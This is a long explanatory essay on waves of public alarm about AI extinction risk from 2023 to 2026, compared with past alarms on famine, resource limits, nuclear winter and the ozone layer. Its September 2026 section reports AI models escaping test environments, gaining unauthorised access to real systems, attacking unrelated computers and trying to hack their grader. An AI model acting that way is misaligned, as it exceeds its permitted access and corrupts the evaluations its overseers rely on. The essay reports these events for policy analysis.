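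The signers asked for AI extinction risk to be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They gave those two only as examples, so leaving out climate change didn't imply that it mattered less, but the statement could be read that way. Some Americans rejected the statement because they thought climate change mattered more. In July 2023 four researchers predicted in the magazine *Noema* that making AI extinction a priority would distract people from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, although the statement had listed the last two alongside AI.

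### Present harms after the first wave

In late 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, checked whether the new interest in extinction risk had distracted from AI's present harms. Grunewald acknowledged being closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics.

In one part of the analysis, Grunewald used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to estimate how far interest in extinction risk raised or lowered interest in 14 other subjects, after allowing for interest in AI generally. The subjects were present harms, such as biased algorithms, and the people and organisations that campaign against them. Ten of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the other four were a mix of increases and decreases.

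| Search subject | Estimated effect of interest in extinction risk | Actual change in searches after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of AI companies | +0.4 | −0.1 |

The estimated effects, given in standard deviations, are all fairly small, and they matter less than other influences at the time. Searches rose for 11 of the 14 subjects. They rose most for copyright, probably because writers and artists were suing AI companies, even though talk of extinction held those searches back according to the model. Grunewald accepted that the model must leave out some things that influenced both kinds of search, so the before-and-after changes are at least as informative as the estimates.

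Funding for work on AI's present harms also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. On November 1, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings, and a slower loss of funding would not have been visible by the end of the year.

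On policy, Grunewald pointed to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency that summer and autumn. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, removing its provisions on present harms along with those on extreme dangers. One would not expect both to be lost together if they were competing for a fixed amount of regulation.

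News coverage followed a similar pattern. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied 31,252 online articles in English from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to pick out the 20,935 that described an effect of AI, then sorted the harms by type. Socioeconomic and environmental harms, a broad group that includes lost jobs and inequality, were the most common, though they were less dominant in India and Israel than in the other four countries. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about people misusing AI, and left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harms.

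The study period covers the whole of the first wave, so extinction clearly did not take over the news. But the study doesn't show how much coverage extinction received. Allaham and colleagues used a list of harms that groups loss of control with ordinary software failures. They also analysed the period as a whole, so their results could hide a dip in coverage of present harms in mid-2023. And they could download only 17.5% of the articles they found, partly because of paywalls, so the study leaves out much of what subscribers to the large newspapers read.

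### Summits turn from safety to opportunity

Governments responded to the first wave most visibly at Bletchley Park, where Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Three of the four discussions on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and one with democracy, rights and fairness. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out, but weaker evidence than the executive order, because an international meeting naturally concentrates on dangers that cross borders.

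The title of the Paris summit in February 2025 no longer included the word "safety". Vice President JD Vance said he had come "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety, as GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reported. He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). European countries and China signed the closing text on responsible AI. The United States did not, nor did Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit. Anthropic complained in a statement that the risks of AI needed more focus and urgency and should be central to the next summit. India, the next host, called its meeting the AI Impact Summit.

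Campaigners kept issuing warnings in the meantime. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. The signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Neither the book nor the statement can explain why public concern recovered in 2025, because YouGov had already measured most of the recovery in June.

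In a January 2026 essay summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024, often in language that resembled religion or science fiction, and that the later enthusiasm for opportunity ignored real threats. He called this vacillation "unfortunate" because he thought the danger was much closer in 2026 than in 2023. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, he compared the slowness of political institutions to that of the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello.

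### September 2026

The second wave of warnings had a more concrete background than the first. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Nobody was hurt, but the companies suspended some tests while they added safeguards.

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in a series of posts on X. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself, and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The next day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026)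 reported 115 million views, which is the safer description because X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen. One person can account for several views, and many people will have scrolled past.

Coxon's accusations were narrower than the reaction suggested. In the interview with Axios, Coxon reported not having seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so. Coxon had worked there for only four months and left two months before any Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes a financial motive for exaggerating less likely. Such a motive is still possible, because Coxon still owned part of OpenAI.

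Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported on September 9 that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, saw a chance of more than 10% that AI would kill everyone within a decade, and thought the company was "trying its best". His estimate was a personal judgement, not the result of a calculation or an experiment, but it came from someone still employed at Anthropic and fitted easily into a headline.

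On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development (Slashdot, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown*, 2026, quoting the *New York Times*). He said he had changed his mind for two reasons. First, since about that summer, AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. Second, in OpenAI's incident, a large group of AI agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that worse could follow as AI improved.

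The essay proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments try to extend the arrangement to countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the first proposal. Amodei also wrote that a pause had seemed pointless in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Studying them, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria".

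Television brought the story to people who do not use X. In an interview reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), Amodei called the speed of progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down". Altman and Elon Musk, founder of the rival company xAI, endorsed the essay. A Chinese account of the American debate, 凤凰网's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026), adds that Trump rejected the call to slow down on September 13, during a visit to Ireland, and that Democrats began using his refusal against Republicans in the midterm campaign.

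On Monday Trump went further, calling the concerns a "hoax" and a "SICK conspiracy" (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”*, 2026) and claiming that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). Vance found it suspicious that companies were asking the government to regulate them, called it a "Trojan horse" and told Americans they "should not be scared" (Sunil, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*, 2026). He had declined to discuss safety at all in Paris, but IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) reported that he now wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that dealt with the risks and kept the United States ahead of China.

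Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that by Wednesday the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen was calling for mandatory safeguards and testing. In eight days the warning had spread from one employee's posts to the president and become a dispute between the parties. Journalists credited it with changing public opinion almost as quickly. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, repeats a remark that one firm's polling showed a year's change in attitudes within a week, but the polling chart was dated September 9, too early to have captured much of the effect.

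Resignations don't always have this effect. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards work, had also resigned on X, warning that the world was in danger from AI and other crises. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) describes a wide debate among people in technology, but no president responded. Sharma wrote reflectively and quoted poets, whereas Coxon accused two companies by name and said when people might die. Coxon also resigned after the summer's hacking incidents, and within four days a colleague's estimate and a chief executive's essay had supported the warning. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

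### Which decisions changed

Two weeks after calling the concerns a hoax, Trump held a meeting at the White House where six companies signed a safety accord. They promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. At the same meeting Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

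The administration had been moving in the direction of the accord before Coxon resigned, although nothing in Trump's earlier remarks pointed towards one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that fear of cyberattacks had already forced officials to improvise regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's newest models and then over one of OpenAI's. Officials privately admitted that a completely hands-off policy would not work. The September warnings may have affected the timing and publicity of the accord more than the policy behind it.

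US dealings with China were just as mixed. During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But by October 2, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

The clearest change came at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) confirmed on November 30 that outside evaluators had begun work inside the company. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment (how well its goals match its developers' intentions). He said no safety incident prompted the delay, which he called "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months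 apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought Amodei should go much further. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay on the group's behalf but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. The group wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei's decision to delay is poor evidence that public attention changes what companies do, because he helped to create that attention and the same private worry could explain both.

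British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that governments, not companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI, as Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*. On November 30 he told a parliamentary committee that AI was close to a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction, and called on all nations to agree that humans must keep control. The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), describes a "Manchester Compact" that Britain hopes to negotiate in 2027, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham had already decided to create and chair a Cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget had provided another £500 million for testing advanced AI, for cyber defence and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

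Only part of that money has much to do with extinction. Burnham spoke the week after a cyberattack on the ministry that pays benefits and pensions. He said the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had made it possible, and he ordered a review of every department's defences. The bill he promised to pass concerns the security of essential services. Talk of extinction seems to have brought AI to the attention of heads of government, who then acted mostly on hacking, testing and human control. Critics in 2023 had feared nearly the reverse, that extinction would push more immediate dangers off the agenda. But hacking may have displaced biased software or lost jobs as the immediate danger governments cared about, and these announcements don't show whether it did.

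### How well Downs's stages fit

The years from 2023 to 2025 follow Downs's issue-attention cycle quite closely. In the pre-problem stage, a small group of specialists had worried about AI for years while few other people noticed. GPT-4 and the open letters then set off the stage Downs called alarmed discovery. The Bletchley summit had some of the optimism he described, with rival powers signing the same declaration. At the Paris summit, politicians dwelt on how caution would slow growth and lose ground to China. By then public concern had fallen too.

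The events of September 2026 fit Downs's stages less well. He allowed for occasional revivals, so a second wave of attention doesn't contradict him, but the stages came out of order. Trump and Vance objected to the cost of slowing down within two days of Amodei's essay, while alarm was still growing, and there was little sign of the confidence that usually accompanies discovery. Downs also expected the people who benefit from a harmful arrangement to resist changing it, but the heads of three AI companies asked for restraint and the government refused. Critics suspect that those companies would gain from regulation, which would make their request less unusual than it looks.

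The larger difficulty is that Downs's explanation of attention, based on novelty, cost and boredom, assumes the danger stays roughly the same. If Amodei is right that a pause made little sense in 2023 but had become necessary by 2026, attention returned because the danger had grown. One vivid resignation could also have set off a sudden wave of attention through an availability cascade. The timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because the hacking incidents that may have been evidence of a growing danger were also memorable news.

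It is too early to say whether the second wave is fading, but Downs's prediction that institutions created during an alarm outlast it has already held up. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when safety had gone out of fashion. The institute kept testing models through the lull in public attention. In November 2026 Burnham asked it to publish its letter briefing him on the risks. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

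## Past alarms: mass famine and nuclear winter

The AI warnings are too recent to check against events, but some older alarms can be partly checked. In the late 1960s, biologists warned that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve. In 1983, atmospheric scientists warned that smoke from a nuclear war could bring darkness and frost to whole continents. The dates given in the famine forecasts have passed, but the war that the nuclear forecast depended on hasn't happened.

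### *The Population Bomb*

World population grew by about 2% a year in the 1960s, faster than ever before or since. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated the population curve and calculated that it would reach infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) revisits the calculation. The exact date was tongue in cheek, but the biologists who forecast famine later in the decade were serious.

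The best known was Paul Ehrlich of Stanford University, who until then had mostly studied butterflies. *The Population Bomb* (1968) argued that medicine had cut death rates in poor countries while birth rates stayed high, so their populations were doubling every 20 to 35 years. These countries had to double their food supply in the same time just to keep people as poorly fed as before. Ehrlich thought their food production had been falling behind population growth since about 1958, and poor harvests in 1965 and 1966 seemed to confirm it. He wrote that unless people lowered the birth rate, famine, war and disease would raise the death rate.

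The book's first line was "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." Ehrlich's dates for the famines changed. They were 1970 to 1985 in a 1967 article quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026), the 1970s in the book's first edition, and the 1970s and 1980s in the revised edition of 1971.

Ehrlich later complained that people quoted his "scenarios" as predictions. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* confirms that he told readers the scenarios were only possibilities. That defence doesn't apply to the opening page, where he wrote that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate", or to his 1970 statement to CBS News that "the end" would come within 15 years.

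The book attracted little notice at first. In February 1970 Ehrlich appeared on Johnny Carson's *Tonight Show*, and thousands of viewers wrote in. By 1971 the book had sold more than two million copies, according to The Conversation's *A long fuse*. Ehrlich's television appearance came two months before the first Earth Day, as the environmental concern that Downs described was growing.

The table compares some of the forecasts with what happened. The forecast about India comes from a summary of the controversy posted on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap.

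| Ehrlich's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1967: India could not feed 200 million more people by 1980 | India's population grew by nearly that much, without famine on the scale he expected |
| 1968: hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s | Famines killed four to five million people |
| 1970: within 15 years, an "utter breakdown" of the planet's capacity to support humanity | World population rose from 3.7 to 4.9 billion by 1985, and people lived longer |
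| 1971: at least ten million would starve in each year of the 1970s, and far more by 2000 | The share of people going hungry fell |

Ehrlich's figure of ten million a year covered all deaths from hunger, including those of malnourished children who died of infections, and one source he cited already put the annual total at 10 to 20 million. Famine researchers count only the extra deaths in acute crises, so their figures don't refute his. But the trend counts against him. He expected deaths from hunger to grow until ten million a year looked like "a mere handful", and the world death rate to rise. Instead, the death rate fell from about 12 per thousand people in 1970 to under 9 in 2000. The food supply grew from about 2,400 calories per person per day to more than 2,900 by 2020. Smithsonian magazine reports that about one person in four was hungry when the book appeared, and about one in ten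 half a century later.

Famine became much less deadly. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* estimates about 130 million deaths between 1870 and 1970 and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022, although the toll has risen again in recent years. These figures are rough. The foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) notes that researchers' methods for African famines of the 1970s to 1990s were often no better than those of a century earlier. But the post-1970 estimate would have to be more than twenty times too low for a forecast of hundreds of millions of deaths to have been right.

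Ehrlich was wrong about the causes of famine as well as its scale. War caused most famine deaths in the 1970s. In Bangladesh in 1974, food prices soared although the amount of food per person had not fallen significantly. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) describes one explanation, in which floods made people expect a shortage, and panic buying and speculation then created one. Meanwhile, farmers raised their yields with better seeds, fertiliser and irrigation. The world's population growth rate also peaked in the 1960s, so the growth Ehrlich was projecting had begun to slow by the time most people read him.

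### Forced sterilisation, and the case for the warnings

The alarm about mass famine did serious harm. In the 1970s, many Indian states made sterilisation a condition for ration cards, water, electricity or medical care. India's government sterilised more than eight million people from 1976 to 1977, as Demsas (2026) writes in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*. According to Smithsonian magazine, China's one-child policy led to possibly 100 million coerced abortions. In Egypt, Pakistan, South Korea and elsewhere, health workers' pay depended on how many women they fitted with contraceptive devices.

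Ehrlich's share of responsibility for this is disputed. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, holds that the Ehrlichs' work encouraged the programmes in both India and China, but also credits it with helping to make contraception more widely available. The World Bank and several large foundations also promoted population control, and India had started a family planning programme in 1952. Ehrlich did not consider himself responsible for the abuses, but he had called for population control in the United States "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". Demsas adds that Ehrlich wanted Washington to send India helicopters and surgical instruments, and to press it to sterilise fathers who had enough children.

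Ehrlich's defenders argue that the famines failed to arrive because people heeded the warnings, and some credit the warnings with spurring crop research. Ehrlich's own book came too late to do that. Norman Borlaug began breeding wheat in Mexico in the 1940s, and the International Rice Research Institute released its most famous variety in 1966, before the book was published. The argument works better for earlier warnings, since fear of overpopulation was one reason American foundations paid for that research. Borlaug shared some of Ehrlich's worry. When he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he said the new crops had won only a breathing space unless population growth slowed.

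Ehrlich also argued that birth rates had fallen, as his book had urged. Lower birth rates may have made it easier to feed people in later decades, but they can't explain why mass famine didn't occur in the 1970s, because most of the people who needed food then were already alive when the book appeared.

### *The Limits to Growth*

In 1972, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included the environmental scientist Donella Meadows published a more careful warning, *The Limits to Growth*. The Club of Rome, a group of business people, officials and scientists, had commissioned it. The team's computer model, World3, linked population, industry, farming, pollution and non-renewable resources.

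Growth in the model reinforces itself, because more people have more children and more factories produce the means to build more factories. But farmland and minerals are finite, and the damage from overusing them appears only after a delay, so the system grows past what it can sustain and then collapses. To show how suddenly this can happen, the book describes a lily that doubles in size every day and would cover a pond in 30 days, but covers only half of it on the 29th day.

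The team ran 12 scenarios up to the year 2100. In the "standard run", which continued existing trends, resources ran short and industry, food and population declined during the twenty-first century. When the team doubled the initial resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. Only deliberate limits on both population and industry produced a stable world. The team stressed that these were not exact predictions, but concluded that without a change of course, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years.

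The book sold millions of copies, and the oil crisis of 1973 made it look prophetic. But economists objected that the model left out prices, which rise when a material grows scarce and so push people to use less of it, find more or invent a substitute. Critics also accused the team of predicting that oil would run out by the early 1990s. The book calculated that if consumption kept growing, known reserves would last 20 years, but reserves five times as large would last 50.

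One forecast can already be marked. The team expected about 7 billion people by around 2000, even if fertility fell. There were 6.1 billion, and the total reached 7 billion in 2011. The forecast of collapse is harder to judge, because in most scenarios it was not due until well into this century. Researchers have therefore checked whether the world is following the path that leads to it:

- The physicist Graham Turner compared the scenarios with 30 and then 40 years of data, and found that the standard run fitted best both times.
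- Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, used a newer version of the model. The best fits were the scenario with doubled resources, which ends in collapse, and one with rapid technological progress, which ends in a milder decline.
- Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted 35 of the model's parameters to match the data. The new version still collapses, but from higher peaks and a few years later.

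These results are weaker support than they appear. The scenarios differ mainly after growth stops, and until then most of the curves rise together. Herrington found that the differences in fit were "rarely big and sometimes insignificant". The recalibration reduced the overall error by 18% but worsened the fit for food, resources and human welfare. Nobody knows the total stock of resources, so Nebel and colleagues used fossil fuel consumption as a stand-in, which tracks how fast people use fuel but not how much is left. A model with overshoot built into its structure will probably still overshoot with adjusted parameters.

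The standard run can soon be properly tested, because the collapse starts in the coming decade in the recalibrated model. If industrial output and food per person are still rising in the late 2030s, the standard run's forecast will have been wrong.

### The bet between Ehrlich and Simon

The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper, and in 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference; if they cost less, Ehrlich would. All five prices fell, although the world's population had grown by more than 800 million, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

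Simon won partly because of when the bet ran. Metals were expensive in 1980 after a decade of inflation and oil shocks, and the price of tin crashed in 1985 when an international cartel collapsed. In 2010 three researchers replayed the bet for every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The result in any one decade depends heavily on booms, recessions and wars. The bet is also a poor test of the famine forecasts, because metal prices have little to do with whether people have enough to eat. It does show that Ehrlich was wrong to expect population growth to drive up prices reliably within ten years.

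### The nuclear winter forecast of 1983

Most early research on nuclear war dealt with blast and radiation. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that burning cities and forests would also fill the air with smoke. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) describes how this could lead to famine:

1. The heat of the explosions ignites materials kilometres away. Where there is enough to burn, separate fires can merge into a firestorm.
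2. The rising hot air carries soot upwards. Rain soon removes soot from the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, where there is no rain, can stay for years.
3. The soot absorbs sunlight. The ground below becomes darker and colder, and less rain falls.
4. Crops fail, even in countries far from the war.

In December 1983, the American scientists Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan quantified this chain of effects in *Science*. They estimated that a war with several thousand megatons of explosives could cut daylight to a few percent of normal and lower temperatures on land to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons, a small part of the arsenals of the time, could have large effects if the bombs fell on cities. In a companion paper on the biological consequences, Paul Ehrlich and colleagues warned that human extinction "cannot be excluded".

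The team acknowledged large uncertainties. Their model was also very simple. It treated the whole atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds to spread the smoke unevenly and no oceans to warm the land.

Sagan announced the findings almost two months before the journal published them, in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers across the United States. Fear of nuclear war was already high. The US Defense Department accepted in 1985 that such effects were possible, but saw no reason to change its policy of deterrence. Soviet scientists ran their own model and got similar results.

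The idea of nuclear winter may have had more influence in Moscow. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that knowing about it had been "a great stimulus" to act. The world's nuclear stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has since fallen to about 12,000. But Gorbachev also had a failing economy to rescue, and the deepest cuts came as the Cold War ended. His statement is good evidence that the idea reached a leader who could act on it, but not that the treaties would have been weaker without it.

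### From nuclear winter to nuclear autumn and back

In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model that included winds, rain and the heat stored in the oceans. The cooling in their model was much milder and shorter than first predicted, and people began to call it "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider judged that the original apocalyptic conclusions now had "a vanishingly low level of probability". They still saw a danger, because even a moderate chill during the growing season could ruin harvests and starve people in countries that took no part in the war.

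Some real fires have tested parts of the theory. When Iraqi troops set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, Sagan warned that the smoke might disrupt farming across much of Asia. It darkened and cooled the Gulf region, but little of it rose high enough to spread further. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 did reach the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed the soot and lifted it above 20 kilometres. The important question is therefore how much soot from a burning city would get that high.

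Alan Robock, Toon and others revived the subject in 2007 with modern climate models. In these models, soot stayed aloft for years, longer than in the models of the 1980s, so even a war between India and Pakistan could cool the whole planet. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues, including Robock and Toon, combined climate models with models of crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve.

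| War | Soot in the upper atmosphere | Deaths from the explosions | Further deaths from starvation within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 100 small weapons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 260 million |
| India and Pakistan, 250 small weapons | 16 million tonnes | 52 million | 930 million |
| India and Pakistan, 500 larger weapons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
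| United States and Russia, 4,400 weapons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In every scenario, hunger would kill several times as many people as the bombs. The estimates assume that international food trade stops and that each country distributes its food to keep as many people alive as possible. Less orderly distribution would raise the death toll, while continued trade or emergency crops would lower it. The largest uncertainty is the amount of soot, which the team took as a starting assumption. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, simulated the fires from the smallest of these wars and found that too little soot reached the stratosphere to cool the planet much. Robock and his colleagues replied that the simulation covered only the first 40 minutes of a fire in a lightly built area. In 2020 a group at Lawrence Livermore, another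 weapons laboratory, found that the outcome depended strongly on how much fuel there was to burn.

### The 2025 assessment and after

The US Congress asked the National Academies to review the dispute. Their 2025 report did not settle it, because the committee ran no models of its own and gave no death toll. The committee found that uncertainty accumulates at every step and is especially large for the fires and how people would respond. Researchers know little about how much fuel a modern city contains, how rubble burns, or how much of the rising soot would be washed out by rain.

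The committee also criticised the war scenarios researchers had modelled. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of large warheads, far more than countries now have, and some assumed that each side would fire its whole arsenal. The committee thought each side was more likely to fire about half, and proposed that future studies start from wars with 2,000, 400, 150 or 1 warheads. Smaller wars would generally make less smoke, but the committee did not conclude that nuclear winter was unlikely.

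Later research points to another danger, damage to the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Zhihong Zhuo and colleagues reported in Vienna in May 2026 that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could damage the layer as much as a larger war between the United States and Russia. Le Page (2026) explains in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* that smoke from fires in the tropics does more damage to it.

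Toon, who helped write the 1983 paper, lectured at Stanford in October 2026 on the state of the research. *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's announcement of the lecture, reports that published estimates of the deaths in a nuclear war range from none to everyone on Earth. No US agency had set up a programme to narrow that range, although the National Academies had recommended one. Some of the work would be fairly simple, such as measuring the composition of smoke from burning buildings, which nobody has done.

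Sagan and his colleagues predicted a nuclear winter if there were a nuclear war. Later models have corrected their numbers, in both directions, but four decades without such a war are no evidence about what the smoke would do. Nuclear winter is sometimes listed as a failed alarm alongside the famines Ehrlich predicted, but those were supposed to happen by a certain date and didn't. Anyone who counts past alarms to judge a new one should therefore leave nuclear winter out.

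## Past alarms: the ozone layer, the year 2000 computer problem and global warming

When people act on an alarm and the disaster doesn't happen, it is hard to tell whether the action worked or the danger was never large. A warning that leads to successful prevention can therefore look like a false alarm, which is known as the *prevention paradox*. (Epidemiologists also use the term for measures that help a population a great deal but each person in it very little.) Judging such an alarm requires estimating what would have happened without the action. Scientists can do that quite well for the ozone layer, but much less well for the year 2000 computer problem. Action on global warming has been partial, so many of the old forecasts can be compared directly with the temperatures that followed.

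### The warning about the ozone layer

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy some of it. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them safe to use but also lets them survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and frees chlorine atoms, which attack ozone in two steps:

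1. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂).
2. The new molecule meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own, which frees the chlorine to start again (ClO + O → Cl + O₂).

Because the chlorine survives, one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it.

Manufacturers replied that this was an unproven hypothesis. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. Panels of the US National Academy of Sciences revised their estimates of the eventual ozone loss from about 7% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979 and only 2–4% in 1984. By then, an observer could reasonably have concluded that the case for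 alarm was weakening.

A year later, Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station each October had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. Nobody had predicted this. The models had left out the effect of polar clouds. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that in winter a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps very cold air over Antarctica, clouds form in it, and reactions with the cloud particles allow chlorine to destroy ozone much faster. Molina and Rowland were right about the cause, but they had not foreseen where the worst damage would occur or how quickly.

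Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, and every country has since ratified it, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The original treaty required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Research flights over Antarctica in 1987 confirmed that chlorine was destroying the ozone, and in 1988 DuPont, which was developing substitutes, announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992. They have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that administers the treaty.

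### Why the ozone case can be checked

In 2009 the atmospheric scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which nobody had regulated CFCs and production had grown by 3% a year. In the simulation, two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and the midday summer sun in a city like Washington could burn skin in about five minutes. Emissions might have done most of this damage even without growing. Laura Revell, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Canterbury, told Axios in *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025) that emissions at the rate of the 1970s and early 1980s would have almost entirely destroyed the layer by the middle of this century.

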